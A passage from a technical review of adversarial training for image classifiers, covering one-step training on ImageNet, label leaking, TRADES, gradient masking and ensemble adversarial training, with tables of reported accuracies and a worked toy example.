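Kurakin and colleagues concluded that the deeper network gained more from adversarial training and lost less clean accuracy, 0.6 points instead of 0.8, but the evidence for this is thin. They appear to have trained the standard Inception v3 with the same recipe in three separate experiments, and its accuracy on step l.l. images at ε = 16 was 73.9%, 74.5% and 75.4%. The deeper network's 74.4% is within that range. At ε = 2 its accuracy was slightly above the standard network's range, at 75.4% compared with 73.5%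 to 74.6%.

Kurakin and colleagues tested width more systematically. They multiplied the number of filters in every convolutional layer by a factor ρ between 0.5 and 2, and trained one network normally and one adversarially at each width. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the number of weights, because each layer then has twice as many inputs and outputs. They measured robustness as accuracy on adversarial images divided by accuracy on clean ones, because wider networks were more accurate on clean images.

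For normally trained networks, this ratio was highest at a medium width. For adversarially trained networks, it kept rising with width, and at double width it came close to 1 for one-step attacks. It also tended to rise for iterative attacks but stayed far below 1.

Later work also found that adversarial training benefits from larger models. Xie and Yuille, who trained on many-step attacks, found that going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy, while the same change in ordinary training added only 0.5 points of clean accuracy. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attack success fell by about 13 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, but its attacks were noise, masks and image corruptions, so the result is weak evidence about resistance to gradient attacks.

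### Why clean accuracy fell

On MNIST, adversarial training had made networks more accurate on clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the error of one network from 0.94% to 0.84%. A larger network overfitted when trained normally, with an error of 1.14%, but its error averaged 0.78% with adversarial training.

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues suggested that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, making the training data harder to fit. This helps when a network has memorised a small dataset. ImageNet classifiers typically still make many errors on their own training images, so making those images harder to fit can hurt performance more than it helps. Goodfellow and colleagues had already observed that adversarial training worsens underfitting in logistic regression. Kurakin and colleagues therefore recommended adversarial training when a network overfits or when security matters.

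Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, tested part of this explanation by varying the number of training images. As one would expect from a regulariser, adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few images, most clearly on MNIST, and lowered it with the full training sets, even with mixed batches of the kind Kurakin and colleagues recommended.

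But Tsipras and colleagues showed that the loss of accuracy can remain even with unlimited data. In their example, a label y is either +1 or −1, and one feature equals y 95% of the time. Another d features each follow a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. Each of these features is nearly useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of only 1/√d. If η = 3/√d, the sign of the average gives the correct label more than 99% of the time.

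An attacker who can change every feature by 2η shifts the mean of the average from ηy to −ηy. The same rule is then wrong more than 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first feature scores 95% with or without the attack. More generally, if the first feature is right with probability p and a classifier has a clean error rate of δ, its accuracy under attack is at most

δ · p / (1 − p).

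With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data can be at most 19% accurate under attack. More data or a larger network would not change this limit, but either should reduce the loss of accuracy if regularisation were the only cause. The example proves that such a trade-off is possible, but not that ImageNet has one.

Batch normalisation is a third possible cause. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) trained ImageNet networks on clean and adversarial images with separate batch normalisation for each, a method they call AdvProp. At test time they used only the normalisation for clean images. The table gives clean accuracy after training with a five-step attack at ε = 4.

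| Network | Normal training | Adversarial training, shared normalisation | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

Adversarial images can improve clean accuracy on ImageNet too. The largest network, EfficientNet-B7, gained even with shared normalisation. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference from the 2016 result to stronger networks and a smaller ε, which makes adversarial images more like clean ones. If adversarial training acts as a regulariser, large networks should also gain most, since they overfit more easily. But size alone isn't enough, because ResNet-200 lost 1.4 points with shared normalisation.

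AdvProp keeps the normalisation for clean images and not the one that handles attacks, so it does not remove the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness. Xie and Yuille measured both on ResNet-152. With the normalisation for clean images, the network had 79.3% clean accuracy. With the one for adversarial images, it had 38.3% accuracy under the 2,000-step attack but only 64.4% on clean images. Shared normalisation could explain a loss as small as the 0.8 points of 2016, but this 14.9-point gap needs another explanation.

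Networks that resist strong attacks are still substantially less accurate on clean images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 30 robust ImageNet networks with normally trained networks of the same architecture and found an average gap of 8.5 points. The 2016 network lost less than a point, but it had learned to resist only a weak kind of attack.

### Failure against iterative attacks

Kurakin and colleagues then attacked the trained network with iterative methods. The table gives top-1 accuracy for a copy trained with step l.l. for 140,000 updates.

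| Attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative least-likely | Normal | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative least-likely | Adversarial | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative | Normal | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Basic iterative | Adversarial | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

At ε = 16, adversarial training raised accuracy under the iterative least-likely attack only from 0.7% to 1.5%, and it lowered accuracy under the basic iterative attack from 25.9% to 23.2%. That drop is well beyond the sampling error of about half a percentage point.

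One or two extra gradient computations were enough to break the defence. At ε = 2, the rule for choosing the number of steps gives 2.5, so the iterative attack takes only two or three steps of size 1. The network kept about 73.5% accuracy against a single step of size 2 towards the least likely class, but only 29.1% when the attack took smaller steps and recomputed the gradient before each one, with the same target class and per-pixel limit. The network had learned to handle the images that a single step produces, but not other images within the same limit.

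Changing the activation function helped only against small perturbations. The best result came from a version of ReLU whose output shrinks again for large inputs. It raised accuracy under the iterative least-likely attack from 30.2% to 47.0% at ε = 2, but only from 1.6% to 2.4% at ε = 16. It also lowered accuracy by about two percentage points on clean images and ten on step l.l. images at ε = 16.

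### The attempt to train on iterative attacks

Kurakin and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, training on iterative adversarial images. They reported, without giving figures, that training took a lot of computation, the network did not become robust, and accuracy on clean images fell significantly. They suggested that resisting so many possible perturbations might require much larger networks.

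Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) pointed out in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* that the earlier iterative attacks lacked PGD's random start. They trained Inception v3 with PGD on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. Its accuracy under the strongest white-box attack they tried was 3.9%, compared with 1.5% for the 2016 network, so random starts alone did not make the network robust.

The mixed batches may have been a larger obstacle. When Xie and Yuille trained ResNet-152 on mixed batches with a five-step attack, its accuracy under a 2,000-step attack was about 0%. When they trained it on adversarial images alone, with the same training attack, its accuracy was 35.9%. Their network and training settings differed from those of the 2016 experiments, but their result shows that training with an iterative attack could work on ImageNet without an enormous network. The effect of mixing also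 depended on the size of the perturbation, since mixed batches gave lasting robustness when Xie and Yuille reduced ε from 16 to 8.

### The argument for indirect protection

Kurakin and colleagues still considered one-step training useful against black-box attackers who have to rely on transfer. The trained network resisted one-step attacks, which had transferred best in their tests. Iterative attacks computed directly on the network could defeat it, but they transferred less often. Kurakin and colleagues concluded that this poor transfer gives "indirect robustness" against black-box attacks.

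The argument was weaker for the basic iterative method, which had transferred far more often than the iterative least-likely method. The transfer rates also all came from normally trained targets. Kurakin and colleagues did not report testing the adversarially trained network on images computed on another network, and a network that resists one-step attacks computed on its own gradients may still be fooled by those computed on another network. By 2018, Kannan and colleagues were warning that attackers could break one-step adversarial training on ImageNet even without access to the network.

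## Label leaking and how it inflates measured robustness

Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 on FGSM images and found that it classified FGSM test images more accurately than clean ones. This result looked too good, so they kept FGSM out of their main training runs. The table compares this network with one trained and tested with step l.l. Both runs lasted 150,000 updates and started from half the usual learning rate.

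| Training and test attack | Accuracy | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Top-1 | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| FGSM | Top-5 | 93.2% | 95.9% | 96.4% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
| Step l.l. | Top-1 | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |
| Step l.l. | Top-5 | 93.7% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.0% | 90.3% |

At ε = 8, the attack halved the FGSM-trained network's top-1 error, from 23.4% to 11.3%. The network misclassified about 11,700 of the 50,000 clean images, and the attack must have led it to classify at least 6,050 of those correctly.

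Robust accuracy cannot really be higher than clean accuracy, because an attacker may also leave the image alone. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write this as

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of clean images the network gets wrong. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Since boundary error can't be negative, the FGSM-trained network's robust accuracy at ε = 8 was at most 76.6%. The test therefore overstated it by at least 12 points.

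Kurakin and colleagues made the same point about the ratio of adversarial to clean accuracy, which they used to measure the robustness of networks of different widths. The ratio here was 1.16, and a ratio above 1 would mean that the attack was improving the network's accuracy.

### What counts as a leaked label

Kurakin and colleagues called the effect label leaking and defined it for single images. An image's label has leaked if and only if the network correctly classifies an adversarial version made using the true label but misclassifies a corresponding version made without it. The definition doesn't depend on how the network classifies the clean image, so a network can leak some labels and still be less accurate under attack than on clean images.

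The definition also doesn't specify which label-free attack to use for the comparison. The natural choice is FGSM with the network's predicted label in place of the true one. If the network classifies the clean image correctly, the two labels are the same, so both attacks produce the same perturbation. With this choice, label leaking can therefore occur only on images that the network misclassifies when clean.

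Comparing accuracy under FGSM with accuracy under step l.l. makes less sense as a test for label leaking. At ε = 16, a normally trained Inception v3 was somewhat more accurate under FGSM than under step l.l., so some of its labels would count as leaked even though it had never trained on a perturbed image.

Later papers use the term more loosely. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) applies it whenever an adversarially trained network is more accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (Vivek, Mopuri and Babu, 2018) applies it when accuracy is higher at a larger ε than at a smaller one. By that standard, even the step l.l. network in the table leaked labels, since its accuracy rose from 72.8% at ε = 2 to 73.4% at ε = 8. But step l.l. never uses the true label, so leaking is only one possible reason for such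 a rise.

### A one-dimensional example

A small invented classifier shows how an attack can help. It has two classes, +1 and −1, and gives each image the score

m + g(u), where g(u) = u − 2u³.

The sign of the score is the predicted label. The number m stands for the image's visible content, and u is how far an attack has moved the image in one particular direction. A clean image has u = 0, and the limit ε allows any u from −1 to 1.

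At u = 0 the slope of g is 1, so a small increase in u raises the score. FGSM relies on that slope and moves u one unit against the true label, to −1 for an image of class +1. If g were a straight line, the score would fall by 1, but g(−1) = −1 + 2 = 1, so the score rises by 1.

An image of class +1 with m = −0.5 has a clean score of −0.5, so the classifier gets it wrong. FGSM with the true label moves u to −1 and the score to −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the classifier gets it right. FGSM with the predicted label, −1, moves u to +1, where g(1) = 1 − 2 = −1. The score is then −1.5, and the classifier is still wrong. The label has leaked, since the classifier is right only when the attack uses the true label. It can use u this way because true-label FGSM produces u = −1 only for images of class +1.

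The same curve also leaves the classifier vulnerable to smaller steps, which a test with the full FGSM step does not reveal. An image of class +1 with m = 0.2 is classified correctly when clean, and the full step raises its score to 1.2. Half a step lowers the score to −0.05, because g(−0.5) = −0.25, and the image is misclassified. An iterative attack with small steps moves u down until g stops falling, near u = −0.41, where the score is about −0.07.

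The table gives the values of m for which the classifier gets an image of class +1 right.

| Test | Correct if |
|---|---|
| No attack | m > 0 |
| Full step, true label | m > −1 |
| Full step, predicted label | m > 0 |
| Half step, true label | m > 0.25 |
| Small steps from the clean image, true label | m > 0.27 |
| Worst u between −1 and 1 | m > 1 |

Using the predicted label lowers measured accuracy only back to clean accuracy. The test still does not detect the weakness of the image with m = 0.2.

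Small steps from the clean image also miss the worst perturbation, which is at u = +1, on the opposite side from the FGSM step. PGD can find it because it starts from a random point. About 30% of starting points lie above u = 0.41, and following the slope from there leads to u = +1. Ten random starts would find it about 97% of the time.

Label leaking was in one respect harder to detect in the ImageNet network than in this classifier, because trying a smaller FGSM step would not have exposed it. The network's accuracy under FGSM was higher than its clean accuracy at every ε from 2 to 16, probably because its training had covered that whole range.

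The blog post *Label Leaking in Adversarial Training* found a curve of the same general shape in a real network, a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM. As the image moved along the FGSM direction, the loss rose to a peak and then fell, and by ε = 6 it was lower than on the clean image. The network had 92.1% accuracy on clean images and 94.8% on FGSM images. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM images had 87.4% accuracy on clean images, 90.9% on FGSM images and 0.0% on PGD images.

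### How the label gets into the perturbation

Kurakin and colleagues believed that leaking occurs because a one-step attack with the true label makes a simple, predictable change that the network can learn to recognise. They found that leaking was weaker with other one-step attacks that use the true label, and that it disappeared when they used an iterative attack or didn't use the true label. These results fit their explanation but don't prove it. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* found a similar effect without true labels and offers a competing explanation.

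The formula for the gradient shows where the label comes in. In terms of the logits zⱼ and the probabilities pⱼ, it is

∇J(X, y) = Σⱼ pⱼ ∇zⱼ − ∇z_y.

Only the last term depends on the true label y. If the network is confident of the right answer, p_y is close to 1 and the sum nearly cancels the last term. The gradient is then tiny, but FGSM uses only its sign, so the perturbation is as large as for any other image.

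The network can exploit the last term only if perturbations for the same class have something in common. *Label Leaking in Adversarial Training* argues that they do, because images of one class produce similar activity inside a network and therefore similar logit gradients. This is an assumption for large networks, but on MNIST a linear classifier could recover the labels from the gradient signs of a small untrained network.

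### Why nobody had noticed on MNIST

Researchers had been training networks on FGSM images since 2014 without reporting label leaking. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the MNIST classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had adversarially trained and found that it leaked labels too. Leaking was greatest at ε = 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, where the network leaked 79 labels on the 10,000 test images.

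That is 0.79% of the test set, far fewer images than the attack still caused the model to misclassify. Kurakin and colleagues list seven values of ε between 0.05 and 0.5 at which the error on adversarial images was higher than on clean ones, so comparing the two totals would have shown that the attack worked.

On MNIST, label leaking could also raise adversarial accuracy only slightly above clean accuracy, because a network that misclassifies fewer than 1% of clean digits has less than one percentage point to gain. The ImageNet network misclassified 23.4% of clean images, so its adversarial accuracy could exceed its clean accuracy by much more.

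### Training without the true label

Kurakin and colleagues recommended training with attacks that push the image towards the least likely class or a random class. The table gives fuller results from their shorter training runs, all tested with FGSM.

| Training attack | Uses true label | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
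| FGSM | Yes | 74.9% | 79.3% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| FGSM with predicted label | No | 76.4% | 43.2% | 42.0% | 40.9% | 40.0% |
| Towards maximum uncertainty | No | 76.4% | 62.8% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| Towards a random class | No | 76.4% | 73.0% | 75.4% | 76.5% | 72.5% |
| Towards the least likely class | No | 76.3% | 72.9% | 75.1% | 76.2% | 72.2% |

FGSM training gave the highest scores under attack, but label leaking had inflated them. It also gave the lowest clean accuracy in the table. Testing with FGSM may have slightly inflated the scores in the last two rows too, because FGSM uses the true label even if the training attack did not. For example, the network trained towards random classes scored 76.5% at ε = 8, slightly above its clean accuracy.

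Training on the predicted label raised accuracy at ε = 16 only from 36.7% to 40.0%, and Kurakin and colleagues did not explain why it helped so little. This is puzzling because FGSM and its predicted-label version make identical perturbations for every image that the network classifies correctly. The difference between 40.0% and 83.2% must therefore come from the training images that the network got wrong. For those images, the true label gives the network new information, while the predicted label only repeats its mistake. That could explain why training on the predicted label caused no label leaking, but not why it gave so much less protection than training towards a random class.

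Some later researchers still used predicted labels to generate adversarial examples for training. *PixelDefend* (2017) did so with FGSM and the basic iterative method on small images, to stop the network from recovering the true label. The ImageNet comparison suggests that this kind of training may be a weak baseline, at least with a one-step attack.

Kurakin and colleagues also tried changing pixels in proportion to the gradient instead of by its sign. When they limited the L2 norm of the change to ε, training on the resulting images had no effect on clean accuracy and gave little protection against step l.l. Under their formula, an L2 norm of 16 spread over the 268,203 values of an Inception image changes them by a root-mean-square average of only 0.03 levels, so the network was training on almost clean images.

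Avoiding the true label in training does not always prevent inflated scores. Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, trained CIFAR-10 networks entirely on one-step adversarial images at ε = 8. They generated these images with FGSM or by targeting either the least likely class or the "most confusing" class, the wrong class with the highest probability. They trained each version with and without a random start, then tested it with FGSM and a seven-step attack, both starting from the clean image.

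| Training attack | Random start | Clean | FGSM | Seven steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | No | 55.2% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | Yes | 89.8% | 55.8% | 46.4% |
| Least likely class | No | 92.6% | 97.9% | 0.0% |
| Least likely class | Yes | 91.4% | 46.6% | 34.1% |
| Most confusing class | No | 86.4% | 70.7% | 37.6% |
| Most confusing class | Yes | 89.9% | 62.6% | 46.8% |

The network trained on FGSM images without a random start classified 99.1% of FGSM images correctly but only 55.2% of clean ones. It had never trained on clean images, whereas half of each batch in the ImageNet experiments was clean. The network trained on images perturbed towards the least likely class also did better on FGSM images than on clean ones. Neither network was robust to a seven-step attack.

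A random start removed the anomaly for both attacks, even though they still used the true label. This supports the idea that predictable perturbations are the problem, since a random start makes them less uniform. With larger perturbations, however, Wang and Zhang still saw severe leaking from one-step attacks with a random start at ε = 16 on ImageNet, and a similar problem at ε = 12 or 16 on CIFAR-10. They switched to two-step attacks on ImageNet.

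*Label Leaking in Adversarial Training* gives another reason to doubt that least-likely targets prevent leaking. Images of one class may tend to have the same least likely class, so the target could indirectly reveal the label. But an attacker who uses only the clean image and the network's weights can't add information about the label that the image didn't already contain. At most, the perturbation can make that information easier for an imperfect network to use. An attack that uses the true label can reveal it even when the image alone doesn't determine it.

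### Testing without the true label

For testing with one-step attacks, Kurakin and colleagues recommended replacing the true label with the network's most likely label, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on the true label. But if the network already misclassifies an image, the attack pushes it away from a wrong class and may push it into the right one. Testers can avoid this by counting every mistake on a clean image as a failure and attacking only the images the network gets right, which also keeps the score from exceeding clean accuracy. The predicted and true labels agree on those images, so the attack is the same with either.

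Their other suggestion was to compare the network's full output before and after the perturbation. The attacker looks for the image X′ within ε of X that maximises the cross-entropy

−Σⱼ pⱼ(X) log pⱼ(X′).

This measures how far the probabilities have moved from their values on the clean image, and the true label does not appear in it. The idea came from *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015), which uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

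D(X, X′) = Σⱼ pⱼ(X) log [pⱼ(X) / pⱼ(X′)].

The two quantities differ only by a term that does not depend on X′, so the same perturbation maximises both.

*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) used a label-free attack for a different purpose, to learn from unlabelled photographs. The method treats the network's current output as a "virtual" label and trains the network to keep that output steady under the small perturbation that would change it most.

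A one-step attack on this objective has no direction to follow from the clean image. The divergence is zero when X′ = X and can't be negative, so the clean image is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. Miyato and colleagues got round this with an approximation based on how the divergence curves around the image, which kept the computation for training to at most three times that of ordinary training. Adding a little random noise to the image before computing the gradient also works.

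### Label-free attacks in later training methods

Zhang and colleagues used random noise in this way in TRADES, a training method that separates accuracy from stability. In its common form, TRADES minimises the average over the training images of

J(X, y) + β · max D(X, X′),

where the maximum is over all X′ within ε of X. The true label affects only the first term, which is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second term penalises any change in the output, and β sets how much that matters. To find X′, the algorithm adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the image and then takes projected gradient steps that increase D.

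Zhang and colleagues arrived at this objective from their split of robust error into natural and boundary error, not from a concern about leaking. Boundary error depends on whether a prediction can change within ε, which one can check without the true label. On CIFAR-10 at ε of about 8/255, TRADES with β = 6 gave 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% under a 20-step attack, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network. A 1,000-step attack lowered the TRADES figure only to 56.4%. Researchers still use TRADES as a baseline. *SORA* (2026) ran it with the same β and ten attack steps.

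An attack that doesn't use the label can still give misleading scores. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained small ResNets on CIFAR-100. In some runs, training accuracy was briefly higher on attacked images than on clean ones, although the attack took ten steps and never used the label.

They tested the finished networks with ten-step PGD and with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. One of the four, Square Attack, uses no gradients. The table compares two runs that differed only in their random seed.

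| Run | Clean | Ten-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

The unstable network looked more robust than the regular one under PGD, but AutoAttack showed that it was about half as robust. Seven of ten runs were unstable with these settings, which included β = 3, while none of ten was unstable at β = 6. Li and colleagues saw a resemblance to the 2016 effect but concluded that these networks had not learned a specific pattern in the perturbation. They blamed gradient masking, in which gradients no longer help an attacker find a network's real weaknesses.

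### Why iterative tests may use the true label

The most widely used tests give the attacker the true label. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), researchers usually report robust accuracy under PGD with a fixed number of steps, and use AutoAttack for a more reliable figure.

The label belongs in the test because it is part of what robustness means. Mądry and colleagues define the goal of training as finding the weights θ that minimise the average of

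max over δ of J(θ, X + δ, y),

where δ is any permitted perturbation and y the true label. A strict test should look for the perturbation that does most harm to the right answer, and for that it needs to know the answer. The true label can't make an exact maximum too low. It causes trouble only when an attack falls well short of the maximum and leaves a recognisable trace of the label in the image.

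FGSM can do both, because it never checks whether the full step raised the loss. In the one-dimensional example, an iterative attack stops near u = −0.41, where the classifier is weak. It does not jump to u = −1, where the classifier has learned to correct for the attack. Its path also varies more from image to image, and Kurakin and colleagues thought this variation was why leaking disappeared. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* also reports that leaking does not occur when networks train on PGD images.

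### The argument for keeping FGSM

Vivek and colleagues rejected the advice to train on least-likely or random targets. They argued that robust training needs strong attacks, and that FGSM is stronger than either alternative. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they computed adversarial images on copies of the network saved during training, then tested them on the finished network. FGSM generally did the most damage, whether the network had trained normally or on any of the three attacks, so they used FGSM in all their experiments.

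Wang and Zhang also found the least likely class to be a weak target on CIFAR-10. Against their network trained on FGSM with a random start, one step towards the least likely class left 75.5% accuracy, compared with 55.8% for FGSM. But they responded differently, by aiming at the most confusing class, which left 55.4%. This attack was about as strong as FGSM without moving the image directly away from the true label.

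The ranking does not hold on ImageNet, where step l.l. was slightly stronger than FGSM against the normally trained Inception v3 at ε = 16.

Vivek and colleagues tried to make FGSM training safer by varying the source of the perturbations. Their method saves a copy of the network each time the training loss drops by 0.2, until the loss reaches 0.5. It then trains on a mixture of clean images and FGSM images, some generated from the current network and others from one of the saved copies, switching copies every quarter of a pass through the data.

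They scored each network by its lowest accuracy on FGSM images from any saved copy. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this worst-case accuracy was 79.3% with their method and 56.1% with ordinary FGSM training. On CIFAR-100, their network's worst-case accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.4% when ε increased from 8/255 to 16/255. This is the pattern they call label leaking, so these one-step scores probably overstate the network's robustness.

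## Gradient masking and attacks transferred from undefended models

Kurakin and colleagues trained their main network on step l.l. images, which are computed without the true label, so the perturbations could not reveal that label during training. The network's 73.9% accuracy under step l.l. at ε = 16 was still misleading. *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, by Florian Tramèr, Alexey Kurakin and colleagues, showed in 2017 that training had made the gradient used by step l.l. unreliable but had left many of the network's weaknesses in place, where images computed on undefended networks could still exploit them.

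### Two ways to lower the training loss

Ideally, adversarial training minimises the average of max J(X′, y), the highest loss on any image X′ within ε of the original. One-step training replaces the maximum with the loss on a single image, the output X₁ of the one-step attack. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that a sufficiently flexible network can make J(X₁, y) small in two very different ways. In the first,

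J(X₁, y) ≈ max J(X′, y) ≈ 0,

so no image within ε has a high loss and the network is robust. In the second,

J(X₁, y) ≪ max J(X′, y),

so images with a high loss still exist nearby, but the one-step attack misses them. Tramèr and colleagues call this second solution a degenerate minimum.

Both solutions are available because the network's weights determine both how it classifies X₁ and, through the gradient, where X₁ lies. If the loss bends sharply close to the clean image, the gradient there is a poor guide to the loss a full step away. The training loss includes no other image within ε, so a low training loss can mean either this outcome or real robustness. The one-dimensional classifier with g(u) = u − 2u³ has the same defect, since a full step raises its score while a half step lowers it.

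A network could also do well in training by memorising what step l.l. images look like. In that case, the images computed from its gradient should still fool other networks, but they did so less often because training had made the attack itself weaker. An undefended Inception ResNet v2 misclassified 38.0% of the step l.l. images made on a normal Inception v3, but only 30.8% of those made on the adversarially trained one. It misclassifies 19.6% of clean images, so the errors the attack added fell from 18.4 percentage points to 11.2.

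*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* describes gradient masking as making the attacker's optimiser fail without moving the decision boundaries much. Some defences mask gradients on purpose, for example by replacing smooth units with hard thresholds. Adversarial training often masks them unintentionally.

### Measurements on the 2016 network

Tramèr and colleagues compared the one-step attack step l.l. with an iterative attack on 1,000 random test images. The one-step attack reached, on average, 19% of the iterative attack's loss on a normally trained Inception v3 and 7% on the 2016 adversarially trained network. When they adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 with the same recipe, the share fell from 17% to 8%. The iterative attack may miss the maximum loss, so the one-step attack's share of that maximum could be even lower.

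The two attacks' perturbations also pointed in less similar directions on the adversarially trained Inception v3, where their average cosine similarity was 0.02, compared with 0.13 on the normal model.

The gradient's average length rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so a flat loss surface does not explain why the gradient attack failed. The network's loss still changed quickly near the image, but the gradient no longer pointed towards the images with the highest loss. Plots of the loss around individual images also showed it bending sharply close to the clean image.

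Masking also appeared on MNIST, where Tramèr and colleagues trained with FGSM using the predicted label, again to avoid label leaking. After this training, the loss from a one-step attack, as a share of the best loss, fell from 17% to 0% in one convolutional network and from 25% to 0% in another. A fully connected network that was close to linear had the highest share after training, 16%, down from 49%.

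One MNIST network mostly avoided this. It used input dropout, which blanks random pixels during training, and its share fell from 25% to 8%, compared with a fall from 23% to 1% for the same architecture without dropout. Input dropout probably helps by making the training perturbations more varied. Tramèr and colleagues did not try it on ImageNet because earlier work had found that it lowers accuracy there considerably.

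Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, tracked gradient masking as it developed in a CIFAR-10 network trained on FGSM images. After 4,000 updates, FGSM and PGD at ε = 8 raised the loss by similar amounts, but after 60,000 updates PGD raised it far more. In a network trained on PGD images, the gap stayed small throughout. The attacks used in one-step training can therefore be effective at first and become less so as training continues.

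### A random step before the gradient

If the loss bends only very close to the clean image, an attacker can move away from that spot before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues built a one-step attack on this idea. It first changes every pixel value by α in a random direction,

X° = X + α · sign(random noise),

and then uses the rest of the allowance on a step l.l. move from the new point:

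X′ = X° − (ε − α) · sign(∇J(X°, ℓ)).

With α = ε/2, the two moves cancel wherever their signs differ, which should leave about half of the pixel values unchanged. Even so, the attack was stronger than ordinary step l.l. against every network tested, while still computing only one gradient.

The table gives top-1 error rates at ε = 16/256, practically the same as the ε = 16 used in 2016. Clean error is measured on the full validation set, and the other error rates on 10,000 random images. The last column gives the error under the most damaging of 20 attacks that Tramèr and colleagues computed on other, undefended networks.

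| Network | Training | Clean | Step l.l. | Random step, then step l.l. | Two-step l.l. | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Normal | 22.0% | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | One-step adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% | 40.8% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Normal | 19.6% | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | One-step adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% | 34.5% |

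Adding a random step before the gradient step raised the 2016 network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps raised it only to 58.3%, so a random direction was a more effective first step away from the clean image than this network's gradient. On the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2, two gradient steps still did slightly more damage than a random step followed by one gradient step.

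Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network on images from the random-step attack. The network then classified more than 90% of such images correctly, but only 18.0% of images made with 20 steps of PGD.

### Why indirect protection failed

The argument for indirect protection relied on iterative attacks transferring poorly and on the network resisting one-step attacks. Tramèr and colleagues also found that iterative attacks did less damage than FGSM when transferred. But the network's resistance to one-step attacks had been measured only with perturbations computed from its own masked gradient.

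Perturbations computed on other networks do not use the target's gradient. Step l.l. images computed on an undefended Inception v4 produced 36.3% error, and the strongest transferred attack produced 40.8%, compared with 26.6% for step l.l. computed on the target itself. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, including using another network's gradient, so if a transferred attack produces more error than a white-box one, the white-box test must have been too weak.

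Adversarial training gave some protection against transferred attacks. Compared with clean images, the worst transferred attack raised the error of the normal Inception v3 by 29.2 points and that of the adversarially trained one by 18.8 points, a reduction of about a third. When step l.l. used the network's own gradients, the reduction seemed to be 90%, from 47.6 points to 4.6.

The random-step attack transfers less well than the plain step l.l. attack. When computed on Inception v4, it produced 31.4% error on the 2016 network, compared with 36.3% for step l.l. Tramèr and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that an attacker without the target's weights might still use the random-step attack by querying the target for its probabilities and estimating the gradient at a randomly shifted image.

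These results also show that masking and label leaking are different problems. Masking inflates a model's score by making the perturbation less harmful, and generating the training and test perturbations without the true label doesn't prevent that.

### Training on other networks' perturbations

To counter gradient masking, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, in which some of the perturbations come from other networks with fixed weights. The network being trained cannot weaken those attacks by changing its own loss surface, so it has to learn to classify the perturbed images.

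They trained three ImageNet networks this way. In each batch, they replaced half of the clean images with step l.l. images computed on either the current network or one of two or three pre-trained, undefended networks. A trainer can compute the pre-trained networks' perturbations in advance, so a batch can take less computation than in ordinary adversarial training. But the networks converged more slowly. The two Inception v3 versions needed 280 passes through the training set, compared with 187 for the 2016 network.

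For testing, they made attacks on Inception v4 and two ResNets, none of which they had used in training. They ran five kinds of attack on each network and on all three together, which gives the 20 attacks used for the worst-case figures. The table again gives top-1 error at ε = 16/256.

| Network | Perturbations in training | Clean | Step l.l., own gradient | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
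| Inception v3 | Own only | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | Own and two other networks' | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
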